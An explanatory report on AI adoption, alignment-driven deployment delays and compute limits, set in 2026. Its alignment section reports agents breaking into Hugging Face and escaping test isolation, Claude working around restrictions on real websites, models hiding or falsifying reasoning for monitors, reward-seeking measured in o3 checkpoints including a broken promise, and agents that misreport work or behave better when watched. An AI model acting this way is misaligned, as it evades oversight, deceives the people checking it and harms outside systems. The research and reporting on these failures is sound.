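An insurance company that wants an agent to settle simple claims needs more than access to a model. The agent needs policy records that may be in a database from the 1990s, and it has to follow rules that experienced staff never wrote down. Somebody must handle the cases it cannot settle. Claims staff must learn to check its decisions, and managers must decide how many to check and who is responsible for mistakes. A better model makes some of this work easier, but the company still has to do it while settling claims the old way.

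In the Census supplement, 64% of businesses using AI had changed nothing in order to use it. Only 15% had trained existing staff, 15% had built new workflows, and just over 1% had hired anyone with AI skills.

Companies that have tried to go further often run a successful experiment but then struggle to move to regular use. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found this at four of the 12 companies where they interviewed software practitioners. Some companies used programming languages, hardware tools and internal definitions that barely appear in any model's training data. One used retrieval to give agents product knowledge, but its developers still avoided AI for code that runs inside devices because reviewing and debugging it was too hard.

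Another safety-regulated company built agents that broke possible malfunctions into scenarios, judged how severe each one was and drew up a table of requirements. The company could not rely on the agents for safety work, which requires a documented account of how a tool behaves and where it fails. Nobody could write that account for a system that may answer the same question differently each time.

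Rapid progress can add to this kind of delay. One company needed to reproduce old results, so it had to make sure earlier versions of its models stayed available. If approving a model takes nine months and a better one comes out every three, a company will always be about three releases behind. It can shorten the delay by approving a process that works with any model, but only if its checks can catch a new model's mistakes.

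The company that had gone furthest in adopting AI kept its work on a single cloud platform and had few old systems to connect, which suggests that old systems slow adoption. But people still had to check its agents' work, so old systems are not the only obstacle.

### Electric factories and the productivity J-curve

Thomas Edison's company opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David showed that in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to supply half.

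A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved relatively little. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the others. But this often required a new factory, and owners were reluctant to scrap an old one that still worked. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, about forty years after the power station opened.

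The 64% of AI users who changed nothing may save some time on emails and documents, but like the owner who bought one large motor, they still do their work in the old sequence.

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson explained why measured productivity may fall before it rises. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. For two years, five of them redesign the work instead of producing. Measured output falls to 95, and productivity appears to drop by 5%, because statisticians do not count the new way of working as output. In the third year, all 100 workers use it and produce 110 units. Productivity then appears to jump by about 16%, although it is only 10% higher than at the start. On a graph, the dip and the rise look like a J.

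Computers followed a similar path. The economist Robert Solow said in 1987 that computers could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did not pick up strongly until the mid-1990s. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting hidden investment linked to computer hardware and software would raise the 2017 level of American productivity 15.9% above the official figure.

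The theory makes it risky to conclude from today's figures that AI will have little effect. But people can also use it to excuse any disappointing result, because during the dip nobody can see whether the gains are late or will never arrive. One way to tell is to check whether firms are making the hidden investment. So far, only a small minority have trained staff or redesigned work, so large gains from reorganisation in the next year or two would be surprising.

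### The case for adoption at human speed

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known argument for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, deciding to adopt those products and spreading AI through the wider economy. New methods can appear every few months, but it takes time for people to learn, organisations to restructure and institutions to change their rules. Better models do not speed up these changes much. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

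AI can be "normal" in Narayanan's framework and still be important. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July talk to AI researchers, he compares AI's likely importance to that of the industrial revolution and expects future jobs to be radically different. He argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work, but he says the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement.

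That exception has become more important since July, because METR found that AI was probably speeding up research at Anthropic. It splits the theory into two claims. The adoption data mostly support the first, that today's kind of AI spreads at human speed. They provide much less evidence about the second, that far more capable AI would still have to wait for people and institutions.

Some critics reply that AI is already spreading faster than earlier technologies. Bengio and colleagues report that people have adopted it faster than the personal computer, with at least 700 million using leading systems every week by early 2026. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, though in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably still below 10%. The comparison with the personal computer is fair for first use, but early computer buyers may have been more committed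 than many of today's AI users, because computers were expensive and anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free.

History also suggests that AI will spread faster than electricity did. Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied technologies from the past two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention, but that newer ones spread faster. The forty-year delay in factories therefore shows that reorganisation takes time, but it is probably a poor estimate of how long AI will take.

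Another reply is that AI can do much of the installation itself. Coding agents can connect old databases, explain undocumented software and test the result, which used to take teams of consultants months. A sufficiently capable agent might need little installation, just as firms do not redesign their operations for each new employee, who learns by reading, asking questions and making mistakes. If Patel is right that firms hesitate mainly because AI cannot learn on the job, much of the delay could disappear soon after it can. But an agent still cannot give itself access to confidential files or settle a dispute between two departments over who controls the work.

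New firms could avoid old processes by building their work around agents from the first day, and many of Ramp's heaviest spenders may have done this. If new firms have much lower costs, established competitors will have to change or lose customers. This could happen quickly in software or marketing. It would take longer across the whole economy, because firms up to five years old employ only about a tenth of American workers, and a new hospital or bank needs much more than good software.

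These replies make it unlikely that AI adoption will take forty years, as electrification did. They also suggest that adoption will be very uneven, with new software firms relying on agents years before hospitals or government offices do. How quickly hospitals and government offices follow depends largely on how much supervision agents still need, since an organisation has little reason to rebuild its work around an agent that needs constant checking.

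### Radiology since 2016

Radiology was an early test of how a profession changes when AI learns its most visible skill. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because he predicted that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, and the ten-year deadline passed in late 2026.

Demand for radiologists has grown instead. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 of them, 55% more than when Hinton spoke. Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress in 2025 that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year. Average pay had reached $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. By then, regulators had approved hundreds of AI tools for reading scans.

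AI use is slightly more common in health care than across American businesses as a whole. In early October 2026, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used it, compared with 24.6% of all businesses, according to Kent Applied. In radiology, reading scans is only part of the job. It took 36% of radiologists' time in one study of three hospitals, which Mousa cites. Radiologists also advise other doctors, perform procedures, supervise scans and teach.

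AI can now do a substantial part of the work of reading mammograms. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, software scored each mammogram for risk and highlighted suspicious findings. Most scans then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. Interim results showed that radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not cause more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance.

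If AI cut the time radiologists spend on all their reading by 44%, and reading took 36% of their working week, it would free about 16% of their time. If demand for scans grew by 3% a year, the extra work would fill that time in about six years. A profession can therefore automate much of its central task without shrinking, especially if faster reading encourages doctors to order more scans.

The trial also shows why evidence in medicine arrives late. Women joined it in 2021 and 2022, and the researchers then had to wait two years to see which cancers appeared between screenings. By the time The Lancet published the results, the software was several generations behind the best AI. Better models cannot shorten the two-year wait, although hospitals could accept other evidence.

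Radiology is weaker evidence about what happens when AI can do a whole job. Concluding from it that jobs are always safe would be as large a leap as Hinton's prediction. The software in the trial helped to sort and read mammograms, but a radiologist still read every one. A system that could read any scan, talk to the patient's doctor and recognise its own mistakes would put far more of the profession at risk, depending on licensing and liability rules.

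### What economists expect

Executives expect AI to have a larger effect soon. On average, those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that over three years it would raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, equivalent to about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%. American workers instead expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

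Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about AI's longer-term effects. The median forecast in every group was that the American economy would grow 2.5% a year, a little above the 1.7% to 2.0% in standard forecasts. Under a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching them on cost and reliability, the experts expected growth to rise to about 4%, and the economists alone expected 3.5%. At 4% growth, the economy would double in 18 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%.

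In the same scenario, the economists expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. The experts attributed about half of that decline, or around 10 million lost jobs, to AI. The economists also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth.

A simple formula helps to explain why growth forecasts vary so much. As a first approximation, AI raises the economy's productivity by

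share of work that AI takes over × average cost saving on that work

In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would affect about 4.6% of work within ten years and cut the cost of that work by about 14%. This implies a total productivity gain of about 0.7%, or 0.07 percentage points a year. If AI instead took over half of all work and halved its cost, the gain would be 25%, or about 2.3% a year for a decade. Adding ordinary growth of about 2% brings the total close to the experts' forecast for the rapid scenario.

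The formula leaves out the possibility that AI also speeds up research and builds more machines, which then produce still more. Economists who include that feedback get much higher figures. In one model that Karger and colleagues cite, productivity grows by more than 18% a year once AI can do the work of most people. Other economists think the work that still needs people will hold back the rest of the economy, however productive the machines become.

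Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because of such differences, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI will improve. Two economists could therefore agree that human-level AI will arrive by 2030 and still expect very different economies in 2050.

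## Does the difficulty of alignment delay deployment?

Yes, but the delays in 2026 lasted only weeks or months. OpenAI paused training twice after its agents broke into or probed other organisations' computers, and Anthropic postponed the training of its next model so that the company could work on security and alignment. Both companies kept releasing other models and using their strongest ones internally. Misalignment also slows users down, because an agent that may misreport its work takes longer to check than one that only makes honest mistakes.

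### What distrust costs the user

Suppose an analyst needs an hour to write a report. If an agent drafts it, the analyst spends five minutes giving instructions and 20 minutes checking the draft. One draft in ten is unusable, and writing those reports from scratch adds an average of six minutes per report. The total is 31 minutes, about half as long as writing every report without the agent.

Twenty minutes is enough only if the agent's account of its work is accurate. If the agent sometimes claims to have made comparisons it never made, or leaves out that a file was missing, the analyst has to reopen every source, which might take 45 minutes. The agent would then save only four minutes per report, even if its drafts were no worse than before.

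| How the analyst checks | Average time per report | Time saved | Faulty reports sent out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-minute check of every draft | 31 minutes | 48% | None |
| 45-minute audit of every draft | 56 minutes | 7% | None |
| 20-minute check of one draft in ten | 8 minutes | 87% | 9% |

The table assumes that a check finds every fault. Spot checks save the most time, and as agents improve, more firms could accept the few faults these checks miss. But spot checks work only if the unchecked drafts are as good as the checked ones. If an agent behaves better when it can tell that someone is watching, the checked drafts will make its work look better than it is, and the firm will have to go back to checking everything.

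Firms today probably check AI's work mostly to catch ordinary mistakes. Some organisations refuse agents altogether. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), citing The Verge, names Charles Schwab and JPMorgan Chase among the services that block them, though banks may do this for reasons largely unrelated to alignment, such as preventing fraud.

### Why models learn to satisfy the grader

In reinforcement learning, the grader that scores a model's attempts is usually a program or another model, and it checks only part of what the developer cares about. For example, a developer may want a bug fixed, but the grader can check only whether the code passes its tests. A model that passes the tests without fixing the bug gets the same reward as one that fixes it.

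Developers can close each loophole as they find it. The larger worry is that a model learns a general habit of doing whatever the grader will reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as a well-aligned one whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, worked with OpenAI on a way to tell them apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took two copies of the same model and trained each on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming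 tasks and calculated

grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader wants them − share when only the leadership wants them

If the first copy used comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the leadership would have a negative gap. Other pairs of copies set the grader's preferences against those of users or against a fictional EU regulation.

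Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run. The later versions sided more with the grader. Gaps between the other authorities' scores stayed near zero, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone. In a separate demonstration, a late version answered 4 when asked for a random odd number, with a stray note indicating that the grader rewarded even ones.

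The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. It made little difference to the early version whether the documents had implied that graders reward honesty or finishing the task at any cost, but it made a large difference to the late version.

The method seems to measure what it is meant to. When Højmark and colleagues tried it on a model that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to cheat, the gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. But the o3 versions came from a run without safety training, and o3 is far behind today's best models. The study is therefore good evidence that this kind of training pushes models towards reward-seeking, but much weaker evidence of how often released models seek reward.

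Safety training may not remove the habit either. If developers penalise a model for breaking promises, it may become honest, or may only learn that this grader rewards honesty. The model would pass the same tests in either case, and the difference would appear only where nobody was grading.

Researchers have had more success with specific failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and flattery, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This suggests that AI could speed up alignment work as well as capability work, but it does not show that the methods carry over to frontier models. A lower score on a deception test is also least informative when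 a model has learned to please its tester. In September, a researcher named Marks said that developers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Fortune, 2026).

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. That looks like reward-seeking, although a motive inferred afterwards is less certain than the result of a controlled experiment.

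Other companies' models behaved similarly. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during cyber testing, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

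| When | What the company did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI paused model development | The Hugging Face break-in |
| August | OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra | Possible "critical" cyber abilities |
| September | OpenAI paused training of its latest models | Agents' unexpected behaviour, including another escape from a test environment |
| October | Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations | Claude's actions on real websites |
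| October | OpenAI stopped training frontier models on the live internet | "Significant risks" |
| Disclosed in November | Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models | Weak safeguards against misuse |
| Disclosed in November | Anthropic limited its own staff's use of one frontier model | Further testing and better monitoring |
| Disclosed in November | Anthropic moved training of its next model from November to January | Security and alignment |

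Only some of these delays came from misalignment. Johnson reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) that Anthropic paused releases because its misuse classifiers, which detect users seeking dangerous help, were not good enough. Even a perfectly aligned model might need such classifiers. Astra's cyber abilities would also have been a concern even if it did exactly what its users asked. But according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Altman said at the time that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI's pauses in July and September are the clearest cases of misalignment delaying development.

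The September pause also suggests that such delays will recur. OpenAI had improved its security after the Hugging Face break-in, but *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the upgrades were insufficient. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the company expects to pause again as AI develops.

So far, the pauses have been short. OpenAI announced Astra's slowdown in early August and released the model in September. Anthropic's training delay is at least six weeks, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). At METR's post-2023 rate, the best models' time horizon grows by about 25% in six weeks. A company that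 falls that far behind could lose its lead, but the delay would barely change the date of human-level AI. Customers will not notice the delay yet, because Anthropic's current models remain available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

The limits on internet access could matter for longer. An agent that will book travel or research suppliers has to handle real websites, which change and break in ways a simulated copy may not reproduce. Agents may learn such work more slowly if developers can't train them on the live internet, and developers who can't test agents there will know less about how they behave once customers use them.

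### Models that may stay inside the companies

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Mills cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some staff think the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models.

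The sources are anonymous and "many employees" is imprecise, but neither company dismissed the concern. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

One proposal is for AI companies to keep future frontier models internal and sell only products built with them, such as products for science or business. This would widen the gap between what AI can do and what the public may use.

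Anthropic objects that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face break-in supports this, because unreleased models carried it out. A company can also gain much of a model's value by using it internally, without selling it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from an unreleased version of Claude, and a model that speeds up AI research is useful to its developer even if no one else has access.

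A company may withhold a model for reasons other than alarm about its risks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic's staff used heavily in August for programming, agent work and producing data. Anthropic said in a risk report that it routinely trains exploratory models it never means to release. In the same report, however, it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", and said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

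### Proposals to slow down

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI was speeding up its own development, and a more capable group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage. Amodei argues that a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the problems that researchers need to study. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could now greatly reduce the risk.

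*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies. Regulators could block the training or release of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. A company would also have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is trying 14 days. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who moved earlier.

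Suppose a company needs 180 days to develop each generation of models and stops all work during the wait. Its pace would fall to about 93% of its previous level with a 14-day wait, 75% with 60 days and 67% with 90 days. The real slowdown would be smaller, because staff and older models could keep working. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, even a 90-day wait would leave it a third faster than before the doubling. A wait of this length would slow an intelligence explosion more, because new generations would otherwise come only weeks apart.

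On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AI companies agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they didn't give a figure for the first limit or say who would enforce it. They want a shared rule because a company that pauses alone falls behind, and they say the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

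They favour perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed as a measure a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A score of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Perplexity is precise and takes few resources to measure, but it could miss much of the ability that models gain from reinforcement learning or longer reasoning.

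Critics doubt that the companies will restrain themselves enough. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Mowshowitz (2026) supports several of the proposed rules in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate and argues that its attempt to lead by example also drives competitors to build superintelligence faster. Anthropic's measures are also easy to reverse. In *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Parekh (2026) notes that Amodei calls them experiments, and in February the company had already softened an earlier promise to pause.

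### How strong a brake misalignment is

Ege Erdil argues in Patel's November interview that misalignment will slow recursive self-improvement. If AIs doing research learn to produce results that merely look good, people have to check those results before building on them. By Amdahl's law, that slower human work would limit how much AI could speed up research. Companies would also have a selfish reason to solve the problem, since research they can't trust is of little use.

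The difficulty of alignment probably causes the least delay where progress is fastest. Capability research is easier to score than alignment research, and a false result in it often fails as soon as someone uses it. Misaligned AI could therefore slow alignment research more than capability research. METR's findings at Anthropic also suggest that present levels of misalignment don't prevent much faster research, because progress there roughly doubled in speed while these incidents were happening.

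Competition also weakens the pressure to delay releases. Between September and November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and Google released two versions of Gemini 4. A cautious company can lose business to a competitor. Earlier in 2026, the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude in a dispute over safety limits, and Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

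A dangerous model can also be worth deploying, at least for the firm that uses it. Suppose an agent saves $50 on each job but once in 100,000 jobs does something that costs the firm $1 million. The expected loss is $10 a job, so the firm still gains $40 a job on average. If most of the damage falls on other people, the firm has even less reason to wait. Developers can release a model with some abilities restricted. OpenAI decided to release Astra broadly even though the model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber risk, but at first gave only trusted testers its strongest cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

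Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, fears that companies will be unable to delay deployment when it matters most. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within a year if they do not slow down, and puts the risk of an AI takeover in that time closer to 10% than 1%. If a company built such a system but held it back, thieves might steal it, because security at the leading companies is too weak. Christiano therefore wants them to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

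He expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking (models exploiting flaws in how they are scored) to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. If he is right, ordinary agents could become trustworthy enough for most office work while controlling superintelligence, the problem that would justify a much longer delay, remained unsolved.

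## Do chips and electricity limit how much work AI can do?

Hardware shortages already limit access to the best AI models, but they are unlikely to be the main obstacle to using AI in ordinary offices before 2028. The chips due to ship by the end of 2027 could run enough copies of the best models to match the working hours of at least 140 million full-time employees, more than the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. Electricity could slow growth much more after 2027, because power lines take years longer to build than chips.

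### Compute for training and compute for work

Training a better model requires a huge number of closely linked chips, while copies of a finished model can run almost anywhere, including on older chips. A shortage of compute for training therefore delays new abilities, while a shortage of compute for running models limits how much work existing ones can do.

Epoch AI, which produces most of the public estimates of AI hardware, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Developers can increase their use faster than the stock grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their needs grew fivefold a year from a 25% share while the stock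 tripled each year, they would need all of it in about 2.7 years. Training would then have to grow more slowly, unless AI-driven research found algorithms that needed less compute.

Training also uses compute that could otherwise serve customers. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* gives a very rough guess that AI companies use 60% of their compute to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments.

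### Why agents need so much memory

Models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains why long requests are expensive. A chip reads the whole request at once, at a speed limited by how fast it can do arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time. For each token, it must fetch the model's weights and the KV cache from memory. The KV cache stores earlier calculations so that the model doesn't have to process the whole text again. The chip's writing speed therefore depends on how fast the memory can deliver data.

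Kimi K2.6, an open model, has 500 gigabytes of weights. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips, whose memory delivers 576 terabytes a second, can fetch those weights in about 0.87 milliseconds, whether it is serving one user or several hundred. AI is cheap because many users share each fetch. But each user also needs a separate KV cache, which grows with the length of the text. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold 3.4 million of its Blackwell chips in such racks. Together they could write about 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million, a fortieth as many, if each contained 128,000.

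Agents send long requests because they keep rereading their instructions, files and earlier steps. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, while people used 1.4 trillion. According to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), long agent sessions now dominate commercial inference.

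### How many workers the chips could match

A short formula gives a first estimate:

full-time workers matched = N × s × u × 3,600 / T × 4.2

N is the number of chips, s is the number of tokens each chip generates per second, and u is the share of chip time spent on useful agent work. T is the number of tokens an agent generates to do an hour of human work. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours, and the 4.2 is the 168 hours a chip can run each week divided by the about 40 hours an employee works.

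For requests of 25,000 tokens, which are typical of coding agents, each of the 3.4 million Blackwell chips could write about 1,760 tokens a second. T, the number of tokens it takes to replace an hour of human work, is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI calculates that Meta's employees each used about a million output tokens a day, or 125,000 per working hour. An agent that writes 35 tokens a second, roughly the slowest speed users find acceptable, also produces about 125,000 an hour. Neither figure measures T directly, so the table also includes a figure five times as high, which is roughly what an Apple engineer would use by spending a reported limit of $300 a day on Claude Opus 4.7.

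| Length of requests | Share of chip time used | Tokens per hour of human work | Full-time workers matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tokens | 50% | 125,000 | 360 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 50% | 125,000 | 30 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 20% | 625,000 | 2.4 million |

The highest of the three estimates is 150 times the lowest, although all three cover the same chips. The estimates leave out other chips, which provided about 60% of the world's AI computing power. But Kimi K2.6 is only about as capable as GPT-5 was in August 2025, and the best models of late 2026 cost more to run.

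Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that chips made with the high-bandwidth memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using the best models. They based this on projected memory shipments, the number of chips that memory could supply, and the number of agents each chip could run. Running nonstop, the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents.

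The formula gives a similar answer for cheap models. If used constantly, the Blackwell chips of 2025 could run about 170 million Kimi agents. Epoch AI expects inference capacity to grow 3.4 times a year, which would bring that to about 2 billion after two years.

AI companies will not devote all their chips to customers' agents. If they used 20% of their chips this way, the best models could match 28 million to 140 million full-time workers by the end of 2027. If capacity triples in 2027, they could match about a third as many at the end of 2026, or 9 million to 47 million. AI could therefore supply a large share of the hours in American knowledge work within about a year, if agents could do the work reliably.

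An agent can do much more or much less work in an hour than a person. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) gives a low estimate of 6.8 million digital employees worldwide, but calculates that they could produce as much code and text as 68 million to 680 million people. Agents have no such advantage in ordinary desktop programs. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 72.7% of the tasks in OSWorld, which tests the use of these programs. People complete about the same share, but agents need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

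### What an hour of AI work costs

Apple's $300 limit would cover about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, at $60 per million, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, at $12 per million. These prices include the cost of the text the models read.

| Tokens per hour of human work | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 125,000 | $7.50 | $1.50 |
| 625,000 | $37.50 | $7.50 |

Li and Bye's figures imply a higher price for the best models. They calculate that selling 20% of the capacity at current prices would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Divided among 20% of their 33 million to 171 million agents, that is $9 to $92 per hour an agent runs, though a fast agent may do several hours of human work in that time.

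Most of these estimates are already below the $25 an hour that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought human-level AI was unlikely to reach by 2043, but they apply only to tasks that today's models can do. Failures also raise the cost of each usable hour of work. If four attempts in ten are acceptable, $7.50 of compute per hour of work becomes about $19 per acceptable hour. Checking the work often costs even more, since 20 minutes of a $60-an-hour employee's time costs $20.

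According to Epoch AI, the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, $7.50 of work would cost about 58 cents a year later. Users' bills fall more slowly, if at all, because users move to better models and let them reason for longer. For example, a user saves nothing if the new model costs the same per token as the old one did and writes 13 times as many tokens.

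### Bottlenecks from chips to power lines

An AI chip combines a processor made in one of the most advanced factories, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a base that joins them, called advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced processors. So factories could make many more AI processors in place of phone processors, but only if the supply of memory and packaging also grew.

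| Bottleneck | State of supply | Typical lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced processors | AI used about 12% of output in 2025 | About 16 weeks before the chip ships |
| Advanced packaging | 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, up from 35,000–40,000 a year earlier | About 8 weeks before the chip ships |
| High-bandwidth memory | Sales of about $35 billion in 2025, up from $18 billion | At least 8 weeks before the chip ships |
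| Data-centre construction | About $35 billion for a 1.1-gigawatt site | Two to three years |
| Large transformers | Demand exceeded supply in 2025 | About two and a half years |
| Gas turbines | One leading maker's orders reached into 2029 | Three years or more |
| Transmission lines | Slow permits and construction | Four to eight years in rich countries |

The times for chips apply only if a factory has spare capacity, and adding capacity takes much longer. The construction and transmission times come from the International Energy Agency's 2025 assessment, the transformer figure from the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie in mid-2025, and the turbine backlog from GE Vernova at the end of 2025.

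Memory was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Three companies make most of it and also supply memory for phones, cars and games consoles. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading AI processors, so a war over Taiwan could cut off most of the supply.

Chips can also arrive before there is power to run them. A single chip draws about 1,000 watts, and a data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Some companies generate their own electricity instead of waiting for the grid. For example, xAI started its Memphis data centre partly on portable gas turbines. These companies then have to wait for turbines rather than transmission lines, but that can still be quicker.

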